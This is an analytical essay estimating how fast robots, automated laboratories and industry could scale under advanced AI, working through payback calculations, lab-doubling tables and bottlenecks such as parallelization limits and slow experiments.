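The second of the two estimates in *The Industrial Explosion* starts from how long a robot takes to pay for itself. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a humanoid robot that can do any physical task as well as a person. They assume that it works day and night, which triples its output, and that AI direction makes it twice as productive per hour as the average worker. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year, so the robot's work would be worth about $240,000 a year. Humanoids currently cost $30,000 to $150,000 to produce, and at $100,000 the robot would pay for itself in five months.

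Davidson and Hadshar then lengthen this estimate to one to two years. A robot's price today includes only a small charge for the factory, because manufacturers spread a factory's cost over many years. If they normally spread it over ten years but the number of robots had to double in one, the charge would be ten times as high. Builders would also have to put up factories within weeks, which would be extremely expensive if they could do it at all. Davidson and Hadshar judge that neither problem is serious at a doubling time of two years.

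A short equation for the factory charge gives a similar range. If *f* is the factory's share of a robot's price and T is the doubling time in years:

$100,000 × (1 − f + f × 10/T) = $240,000 × T

The left side is the price of a robot with the higher factory charge, and the right side is what a robot earns in T years. If the factory accounts for 30 percent of the price, T is 1.3 years. Even if it accounts for the whole price, T is 2.0 years.

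Finally, Davidson and Hadshar suppose that half the cost of a robot goes to human thinking, such as engineering and management. AI could do this work very cheaply, so they halve the doubling time, to about a year or less. In the equation, halving the price shortens the doubling time by only about 30 percent, because faster doubling raises the factory charge again. The doubling time is then 0.9 to 1.4 years, still about a year.

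The weakest assumption in the calculation is that a robot's work is worth $240,000 a year, which holds only while human wages set the price of manual labour. As the number of robots grew, competition between them would lower that price. If it fell by three quarters, the simple payback time would rise from five months to 20.

### Why industrial growth depends little on robot prices

Binder's payback time is even shorter, at six weeks. *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and does work worth $30 an hour for all 8,760 hours of the year, which comes to about $260,000 a year. A $100,000 body would take about four and a half months to pay for itself, so Binder disagrees with Davidson and Hadshar mainly about the price of the body.

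Binder derives his growth rates from input–output tables rather than from this payback time. He adds two industries to the tables, one that makes robot bodies and one that runs data centres. Every other industry must then buy computing for all the workers it replaces, and bodies for those who do physical work. One body replaces about four full-time workers because it works around the clock. One server, which costs $425,000 including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130 workers. That last number is very uncertain because it relies on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, for which plausible values span four orders of magnitude.

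To allow for such errors, Binder also calculates growth with robots and computing ten times as expensive:

| Use of existing plants | Free labour | Central costs | Ten times the central costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| Round the clock, with realistic downtime | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| Every hour of the week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 |

Making robots and computing ten times as expensive would cut the growth rate by less than half, because factories, machines and power stations are most of what the economy has to reproduce. One divided by the growth rate is roughly the number of years the economy's output would take to replace all its capital. If labour were free and plants were used as they are today, this would be 1.64 years. Robots and computing add about 0.15 years at central cost estimates and 1.4 years at ten times those costs. They would have to cost about 13 times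 as much to halve the growth rate from 56 percent a year. At a hundred times the cost, growth would fall to about 6 percent a year.

A tenfold rise in these costs increases the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years, so Binder's later claim that it would not affect growth significantly is too strong. His main conclusion holds, because the resulting growth of 0.33 a year is still explosive.

### Robot prices and production forecasts

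Binder puts the price of current humanoids in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, close to his tenfold case, and attributes the price to small production runs and custom engineering. But the Chinese company Unitree already sells a child-sized humanoid for about $13,500, and Tesla is reportedly aiming for $20,000 for its full-size Optimus.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd uses a robot price of about $100,000 and thinks it reasonable to expect the price to fall 20 percent with each doubling of production. At that rate, it would reach Binder's $30,000 once production had grown roughly 40-fold.

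Epoch AI estimated how quickly humanoid robot production could rise if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. The forecast assumes that money is practically unlimited, people run the factories and robots do not help build more robots. Under these assumptions, companies could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, compared with about 16,000 in 2025. Five to ten million a year is plausible, but more than 15 million would require unusual luck.

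Much of the first year would go into building factories. Epoch AI expects a new factory to take six to nine months in China and at least two years in most Western countries, although an American carmaker could convert an existing plant in six to ten months. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. A humanoid needs about six of one common type, and manufacturers worldwide make about three million of that type a year. That is enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody used them for anything else. With very strong demand, manufacturers could plausibly raise output of reducers 10- to 30-fold.

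This shortage might affect laboratories more than warehouses. A warehouse robot can do useful work with a simple gripper, but a robot that opens small tubes and connects fine hoses may need better hands. Epoch AI bases its figures on a robot with fairly simple hands and notes that very dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers.

Ordinary robot arms are much less scarce. Companies make about 570,000 a year. M2PC, the large automated laboratory under construction in Washington State, needs 97 robots. If similar arms are suitable, 1 percent of a year's production could equip almost 60 such laboratories.

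### Automation for repeated experiments

Robots already run experiments without people when the procedure stays the same. NC State's *Meet Rainbow* (2025) describes a laboratory where several robots search for better quantum dots, tiny semiconductor particles used in displays and solar cells. The laboratory can run and analyse up to 1,000 experiments a day without human help.

Such systems can also be cheap. Undergraduates at the University of Chicago built one for less than $100,000, about a tenth of the cost of earlier commercial attempts. It grows thin silver films, adjusting its settings after each try, and needed an average of 2.3 tries to produce a film with the desired optical properties. But it can't test a battery or grow a cell culture, so buying ten copies would increase the world's capacity for only one kind of experiment.

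Even fixed automation needs people when something breaks. The A-Lab in Berkeley, California, makes and tests new materials overnight, and repeats the cycle of experiment and analysis about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Sisson (2026) reports in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* that a jammed rack or spilled sample can stop the work. The system then alerts a graduate student, who checks the cameras from bed and tries to fix the problem.

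The capacity lost to such faults depends on how quickly someone responds. Suppose a laboratory runs for ten hours between faults. It works 91 percent of the time if a person clears each fault in an hour, but only 56 percent if each fault goes uncleared for eight hours, until morning. With one-hour repairs, a hundred laboratories would need about 220 hours of technicians' work a day, so the supply of technicians could limit the number of laboratories even if robots were free.

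Running more experiments does not always produce more knowledge. In 2023, the A-Lab's researchers reported dozens of new materials, but the journal later corrected the paper after other scientists questioned whether the materials were new.

### Robots that handle new procedures

Much laboratory work changes too often for fixed automation. A robot that replaced a technician would have to pick up unfamiliar containers, open instruments designed for human hands and recover from mistakes. *Position* (2025), a paper on AI for laboratories, lists transparent materials, small volumes of liquid and strict safety rules among the particular difficulties of laboratory work.

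*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) assessed robots on specific industrial, household and navigation tasks. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people. In warehouses, they could pick varied items with more than 99 percent reliability, but inserting small objects precisely was still difficult. Developers rarely showed that a skill worked with new objects or in new places. Rivière and Denain expect purpose-built machines to outperform a general robot at a single repeated task.

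These speeds change the payback calculation. A robot that works at a fifth of human speed but for three times as many hours does 60 percent as much work as one person. That work is worth $24,000 a year at the wage Davidson and Hadshar use, so a $100,000 robot would take more than four years to pay for itself. In Binder's model, the slower speed has the same effect as making the robot's body five times as expensive, and industry could still double in less than two years as long as the robots could do every task.

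Robots cannot yet do this, but they are improving quickly. In November, *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest model for controlling robots. A Chinese news report, *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), describes a trial at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into containers in the order the production line needed, with a 96 percent success rate. The company did not disclose how many trials it ran or how long they lasted. On a separate set of more than 200 tasks, including pipetting, success rates were 30 to 100 percent higher than with an earlier model, and the robots worked 20 to 30 percent faster.

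A 96 percent success rate per step would be too low for many laboratory procedures. A robot with that rate would complete a 19-step procedure without an error only 46 percent of the time. At 99.9 percent per step, it would do so 98 percent of the time.

Tasks that require fingers are harder than sorting brackets. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports results for DeepMind's previous model, from July. The five tasks for a humanoid's dexterous hands included unscrewing a light bulb, which it did in 92 percent of attempts, screwing one in (36 percent) and closing a ziplock bag (40 percent). Putting a lid on a sample tube is probably more like screwing in a bulb than like sorting brackets.

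General-purpose language models can also control robots, but Anthropic found that the results depend heavily on how developers connect the model to the robot. Language models mostly failed when they had to move the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) adds that language models are slow to issue commands and may be less reliable than established robotic systems, though he suspects that developers can overcome both problems.

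Binder argues that better AI will solve most of these problems because the hardware is already good enough. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and surgeons operate through robots. If a person can do skilled work through a machine, a sufficiently capable AI should be able to do it too.

Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* gives some support to this view. The designer of a well-known set of tests for household robots had expected that turning a key would require a sense of touch, but robots learned to do it with cameras alone. However, they learned each task from hundreds of demonstrations in which a person controlled the robot. A factory can repeat a task millions of times after this training, while a laboratory may need the procedure for only a week.

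### The Self-Building Labs experiment

Researchers in Toronto and Amsterdam have tested whether AI can prepare a laboratory for new procedures itself. Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Building Labs*, gave an AI system a scientific goal, photographs of the laboratory and access to the controls of its instruments. The system, which uses OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Astra, works in several steps:

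1. It builds a digital twin, a simulated copy of the laboratory and its equipment.
2. It works out which skills the experiment requires and which ones are missing.
3. It develops the missing skills in simulation, then refines them on the real robot with cameras and force sensors.
4. It saves successful actions as ordinary programs that the robot can repeat.

The last step was necessary because the AI took too long to reason through every movement during a chemical procedure. The saved programs run without the AI unless something unexpected happens. In effect, the system turns each new procedure into fixed automation.

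In the main experiment, the system made quantum dots in a plate with 96 small wells. It wrote a program of 236 commands for a pipetting robot, which mixed the ingredients in different proportions. A robotic arm then sealed the plate and loaded it, in 19 stages, into an instrument that kept it at 60 °C and measured the light from each well for eight hours. The measurements showed which mixtures glowed most strongly.

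People still prepared the starting solutions by hand, pipetted them into the source plate, and approved the system's plan before it ran. A robotic arm, a pipetting robot and the other instruments were already in the room. The experiment therefore shows that AI can connect existing equipment for a new purpose, which is only one part of building a laboratory.

In other tests, the system designed, 3D-printed and installed a small holder for sample vials. It also learned to open the drawer of a chemical analyser built for human hands and load a plate with sub-millimetre accuracy. On an automated chemistry platform in Amsterdam, it built a digital twin and a model of the 28 fluid channels in about 90 minutes, then ran ten reactions under expert supervision. An operator had to help it find the right needle depth because the cameras could not show it.

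Some of the most ambitious demonstrations took place only in simulation. These included coordinating robots at several workstations and carrying samples between floors of a building. During development, people had to step in when AI agents acted on wrong assumptions or argued with each other without reaching a decision. Some instruments failed without reporting an error, so the AI could not detect the failure.

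Bai and colleagues have not yet measured how much engineering time the system saves or whether it improves from one project to the next. These measurements would be especially useful for takeoff models, because if AI could reliably adapt a laboratory within hours, the same robots and instruments could serve many more kinds of research.

Instrument makers could also make the robots' work easier. The A-Lab's researchers once had to attach an artificial finger to a machine so that robots could start it. An instrument with a digital start command and a tray that opens automatically would need neither a finger nor a dexterous hand. Laboratories would have to replace or modify many existing instruments to benefit, but new ones could include these features.

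### When robot cost matters more for laboratories than for factories

A laboratory robot may spend much of its time waiting for a culture to grow or an instrument to finish. The table shows how the payback time changes if the robot is used less, works more slowly or costs more, assuming human labour is worth $30 an hour.

| Robot | Price | Hours of useful work a year | Speed compared with a person | Payback time |
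|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binder's factory robot | $30,000 | 8,760 | The same | 6 weeks |
| Laboratory robot used 40 hours a week | $30,000 | About 2,000 | The same | 6 months |
| Slow laboratory robot | $30,000 | About 2,000 | One fifth | 2.5 years |
| Slow and expensive laboratory robot | $100,000 | About 2,000 | One fifth | 8 years |

Laboratories can shorten these times by sharing robots or running several experiments at once. A robot that can do a specialist's work also saves more than $30 an hour.

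Frequently reconfiguring a robot can cost more than buying it. Suppose engineers charge $20,000 to set up each new procedure. A factory that keeps the same procedure for five years pays an average of $4,000 a year. A laboratory that changes its procedure every month pays $240,000 a year, eight times the price of a $30,000 robot. AI could greatly reduce this cost, but the robot would still need time to practise. If it practised for one week of every four, the laboratory would lose a quarter of its capacity.

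Robot cost also matters more where skilled manual work is a large part of an experiment. Suppose a laboratory has $1 million worth of buildings and instruments and needs four full-time technicians. One of Binder's robots could replace all four, adding only 3 percent to the cost. The laboratory would need 20 of the slow, expensive robots in the table to do the same work, at a total cost of $2 million. The same investment would pay for only about a third as many laboratories. Those 20 robots would add just 20 percent to the cost of a factory with $10 million of machinery.

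## How the conclusions change with the laboratory doubling time

Laboratory growth depends on construction times, robot costs and investors' priorities, and the evidence on all three is compatible with very different rates. Laboratory capacity might double every 20 years, as US research capital has done in recent decades, or every year if it kept pace with automated industry. A simple calculation illustrates how much the difference matters. It does not come from any of the published models, and it is not a forecast.

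### Counting progress in years of experiments

Take as the unit the experiments that the world's laboratories do in one year today. If capacity never grows, 100 years' worth of experiments takes 100 years. If capacity doubles every T years, laboratories finish N years' worth after this time:

time = T × log₂(1 + 0.693 × N/T)

Here log₂(x) is the number of doublings needed to get from 1 to x, so log₂(8) is 3. With N at 100 and a doubling time of two years, the expression in brackets is 35.7, which takes 5.2 doublings, or about 10 years, to reach.

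If AI learns ten times as much from each experiment from the start, ten years' worth of experiments yields as much knowledge as 100 years' worth would today, so N falls to 10. The last two columns of the table add a two-year wait before any new laboratory opens. Existing laboratories keep working during the wait, so the formula uses N − 2 and adds two years to the result.

| Doubling time of capacity | Learning as today | Ten times the learning | Learning as today, two-year wait | Ten times the learning, two-year wait |
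|---|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 100 years | 10 years | 100 years | 10 years |
| 20 years | 43 years | 8.6 years | 45 years | 9.1 years |
| 5 years | 20 years | 6.3 years | 21 years | 7.4 years |
| 2 years | 10 years | 4.3 years | 12 years | 5.8 years |
| 1 year | 6 years | 3.0 years | 8 years | 4.7 years |
| 0.5 years | 3.6 years | 1.9 years | 5.5 years | 3.8 years |

Better experiments make it less important to build more laboratories. If researchers learn as much from each experiment as they do today, shortening the laboratory doubling time from 20 years to six months saves about 40 years. If they learn ten times as much, it saves less than seven years, because today's laboratories could do the necessary experiments within a decade even if nobody expanded them.

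Better experiments also matter less when laboratories are built quickly. Learning ten times as much per experiment has about the same effect as having ten times the capacity, which takes about 3.3 doublings. If capacity doubles every six months, those doublings take less than two years, so better experiments save only about 1.6 years. If capacity doubles every 20 years, better experiments save about 35 years.

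Whether AI could learn ten times as much is uncertain. With an elasticity of 0.7 and an equipment weight of 0.3, the CES function limits the gain to a factor of about 17, but the limit falls to about 5 in a field where equipment accounts for half of the costs. The gain would probably also build up over several years, which would lengthen all the times in the table.

The two-year wait matters most when everything else is fast. It doubles the shortest time in the table, from 1.9 to 3.8 years, but adds only half a year to the 8.6 years required when laboratories grow slowly. Two years is longer than recent conversions of existing rooms have taken, but shorter than most new laboratory buildings take.

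An 18-month takeoff leaves little time for experiments in any of these cases. Laboratories that double every year with no initial wait do 2.6 years' worth of experiments at the starting rate in that time. Learning ten times as much from each experiment would make that equivalent to 26 years' worth. With a two-year wait before the doubling begins, the figures are 1.5 and 15 years' worth.

### Why a century of progress may need more than a century of experiments

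A hundred years of experiments at today's rate would probably produce less than a century of technological progress, because new ideas get harder to find. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore define a century of progress as what the world would achieve in a hundred years if the number of researchers kept growing by 4 percent a year.

If experiments also grew by 4 percent a year, the world would do about 1,260 years' worth of them over that century. In Jones's equation, with λ at one, technology depends only on the total amount of research ever done, however quickly researchers do it. To make the same progress in a decade, laboratories would therefore have to do the equivalent of all 1,260 years' worth in that time. The table shows how much more AI would have to learn from each experiment for this to be possible.

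| Doubling time of capacity | Experiments done in ten years | Gain needed for 100 years' worth | Gain needed for 1,260 years' worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No growth | 10 years' worth | 10 times | 126 times |
| 20 years | 12 years' worth | 8 times | 106 times |
| 5 years | 22 years' worth | 5 times | 58 times |
| 2 years | 89 years' worth | 1.1 times | 14 times |
| 1 year | 1,476 years' worth | none | none |

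Laboratory growth matters much more for reaching 1,260 years' worth of experiments than for reaching 100. A tenfold gain in learning would be enough for the smaller target even without new laboratories, but the larger target would also require laboratory capacity to double in less than two years.

The figure of 1,260 years depends heavily on how fast laboratories would have grown without AI. At 1.3 percent a year, the recent growth rate of US university research space, the century would include only about 200 years' worth of experiments.

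MacAskill and Moorhouse use a similar calculation to estimate that total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold. In their model, making progress ten times faster takes about 21.5 times as much effort, and keeping up that pace takes another 29-fold increase over the decade.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) accepts that research gets harder but suggests that this may slow progress only slightly once hundreds of thousands or millions of AI researchers are at work. This is a good argument for fields where thinking is the main input, but in a field that depends on experiments, a million AI researchers would help only to the extent that they learned more from each experiment or got more laboratories built.

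### Limits on parallel work

The calculation also assumes that a thousand experiments done at once yield as much knowledge as a thousand done one after another. Trammell (2026) explains why this is unlikely in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. A factory that doubles all its inputs can make twice as many of the same goods, but two research teams that make the same discovery achieve no more than one team would.

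Trammell, who is head of economics at Epoch AI, proposes that models include "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let many researchers divide up work and combine their results. His rule amounts to this formula:

effective research input = the smaller of (raw research input, parallelization technology)

If a project has a million AI researchers but can usefully coordinate only ten thousand, it progresses as if it had ten thousand. Adding another million would not speed it up until coordination improved.

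What happens after AI automates research depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research input grows, standard models of an intelligence explosion still apply.
- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than technology in general, an explosion still occurs, but more slowly.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

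Trammell thinks parallelization technology has usually kept up, but nobody has measured whether it could keep up with automated research. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed period and measuring the group size at which additional agents stop helping.

The main reply is that AI systems should be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment logs without years of training. Trammell accepts much of this and adds, in Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, that where a company would hire four employees, developers could build a single mind four times as large, which could relieve the bottleneck quickly. But he expects easier coordination to bring a large one-time jump, after which a fast-growing population of AI researchers could reach the limit again.

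This reply is weaker for laboratories. A larger mind can keep a whole research programme in view, but it still has to wait for one experiment to finish before designing the next. Trammell calls this constraint the serial depth of experiments. Faster chips can shorten a chain of computations, but the time a chain of chemical reactions takes depends on how fast each reaction runs.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's model of limited parallel work gives a sense of how much this could matter. Its equation is:

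rate of progress = θ × ln(S)

S is research effort and θ is a constant. The units are set so that 1 percent more effort currently speeds up progress by 0.75 percent. Each doubling of effort then adds about half of today's pace, whereas in the usual equation it multiplies the pace.

If the same rule applied to laboratories, 100 years of progress at today's pace would take about 18 years with capacity doubling every year, compared with six in the earlier calculation. Doubling every six months would shorten this only to about 13 years. With annual doubling and ten times the learning per experiment, it would take 4.6 years. Better experiments therefore become more valuable when parallel work is hard, because they raise the pace without requiring more experiments at once. The rule is speculative, and MacAskill and Moorhouse use it only to test their conclusion.

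### Experiments that take a fixed time

Some experiments take years because they measure long-term outcomes, such as whether a coating resists corrosion, a battery keeps its capacity or a drug slows ageing. Engineers can sometimes speed up wear with heat or heavy loads, but they still need slow tests to confirm that the fast ones predict real wear.

Suppose a new alloy has to survive a five-year corrosion test. If capacity doubles every six months, the world's laboratories do 100 years' worth of experiments in 3.6 years, before the first corrosion test ends. They could test a thousand alloys in parallel and probably find a better one, but the result would still take five years. If metallurgists needed that result to design the next alloy, they could test only two generations in a decade.

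Duraisamy, in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, uses Amdahl's law, a formula from computer design, to estimate the effect on whole fields:

overall speed-up = 1/(1 − f + f/S)

In this formula, f is the share of the work that AI can accelerate and S is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI can speed up 90 percent of mathematics without limit, mathematics advances ten times faster. In commercial aviation, Duraisamy guesses that AI can help with 30 percent of the work, which gives a speed-up of about 1.4 times. Manufacturers would still have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and satisfy regulators.

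These shares are guesses and could change. For example, a simulation that regulators trusted could replace some flight tests, which would raise f. The formula is also stricter than the CES function, because it treats every step as essential and lets none replace another. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* uses a more general model, with separate quantities for the strength of the bottlenecks, the share of tasks that AI performs, and AI's productivity at those tasks.

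MacAskill and Moorhouse respond that a fixed lag of a few years would delay the start of a decade with a century's worth of progress, but would not prevent it. This is convincing if each discovery has to pass one slow test at the end, because researchers can keep making new discoveries while they wait for the results. It is less convincing if each generation of a technology depends on long tests of the previous one, because the delay then recurs with every generation.

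Some fixed delays are administrative rather than physical. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, points out that approvals for research on people and animals, biosafety permits and data-sharing agreements all take many months. In 2020, the US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that one reason may have been a rule requiring the agency to announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. Governments can change rules like this, but they cannot change biological growth cycles or the time it takes to condition a catalyst, which *The AI industrial explosion part 3* counts among the delays that even advanced AI could not eliminate.

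### Which conclusions depend on laboratories

The table shows how three pessimistic assumptions, applied one at a time, affect four conclusions about takeoff. "Slow laboratories" means that laboratories double every 20 years. "Long buildout" means an effective lag of about two years for buildings, or a two-year wait for the first new laboratories. "Costly robots" means that robots and the computing that replaces human thinking are each ten times as expensive as in Binder's central estimate.

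| Conclusion | Slow laboratories | Long buildout | Costly robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI software research accelerates without new hardware | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| A century of physical technology in a decade | Fails unless AI learns at least eight times as much per experiment, and perhaps 100 times | Survives only if capacity then doubles about every year, or AI learns much more per experiment | Weaker, especially where experiments need skilled manual work |
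| World output grows by 30% a year | Survives if AI and robots can already do nearly all work | Survives, but starts years later | Survives, but may fail in combination with delays and high consumption |
| Industry doubles every year | Survives once capable robots exist | Slows to about 1.4 years | Slows to 1.5 to 2 years |

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) concludes from past progress that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns if AI automates AI research. Slow construction and expensive robots don't affect this conclusion, because the experiments run on existing computers. A shortage of computing power and limits on parallel work are greater threats to it.

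The conclusion about a century of progress in physical technology depends most on laboratories. MacAskill and Moorhouse's original claim is easier to satisfy because it averages over all fields, including mathematics and computer science. A century of progress in physical technology alone requires either very fast laboratory growth or a very large gain per experiment.

If the cost of robots only makes each laboratory more expensive, it matters less than the doubling time. If new laboratories cost three times as much, the same budget builds a third as many, which sets capacity back by about 1.6 doublings, or 19 months if capacity doubles every year. It would be more serious if robots could not do the work at all, because laboratories could then expand only as fast as they trained technicians.

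Output can grow 30 percent a year without new discoveries if machines can reproduce the whole workforce. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models in which automating production alone raises growth sharply, while automating research alone may not. The share of the economy that AI and robots can take over is therefore the more important question. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, expects the large gains only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links.

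Growth also exceeds 30 percent a year by less than the headline estimates suggest. In *The AI industrial explosion part 1*, the summary growth rate with round-the-clock staffing is 0.59 a year, but it falls to 0.32 once people consume part of the output. The rate is only 0.46 if robots and computing are ten times as expensive, even before any delays. If consumption reduced that rate by the same proportion, growth would be about 0.25 a year, below the 30 percent threshold. Running plants every hour of the week or switching to production methods that need less capital could raise it again.

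Growth would also take several years to reach 30 percent. *The AI industrial explosion part 2* estimates that, with half of output saved and an average construction lag of six months, energy production first doubles after 4.3 years and doubles again 2.3 years later. The average growth rate is therefore about 16 percent a year during the first doubling and 30 percent during the second.

Once capable robots exist, the conclusion that industry doubles annually does not depend on new laboratories, because the estimates by Binder and in *The Industrial Explosion* both rely on existing physical technology.

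But engineers have to develop those robots first. Suppose this takes 20 years' worth of robotics experiments at today's rate. The work then takes about 15 years if robotics laboratories double every 20 years, and about four if they double every year. With ten times the learning per experiment, these times fall to 1.9 and 1.3 years.

Robotics may depend less on laboratories than most physical fields do. MacAskill and Moorhouse, like Binder, expect better AI to solve robot control, and developers can do part of the training in simulation. But engineers still have to test how long a robot's hands and gearboxes last under real loads. If a shortage of test facilities delayed that work, the industrial explosion would start later but could then grow at the same rate.
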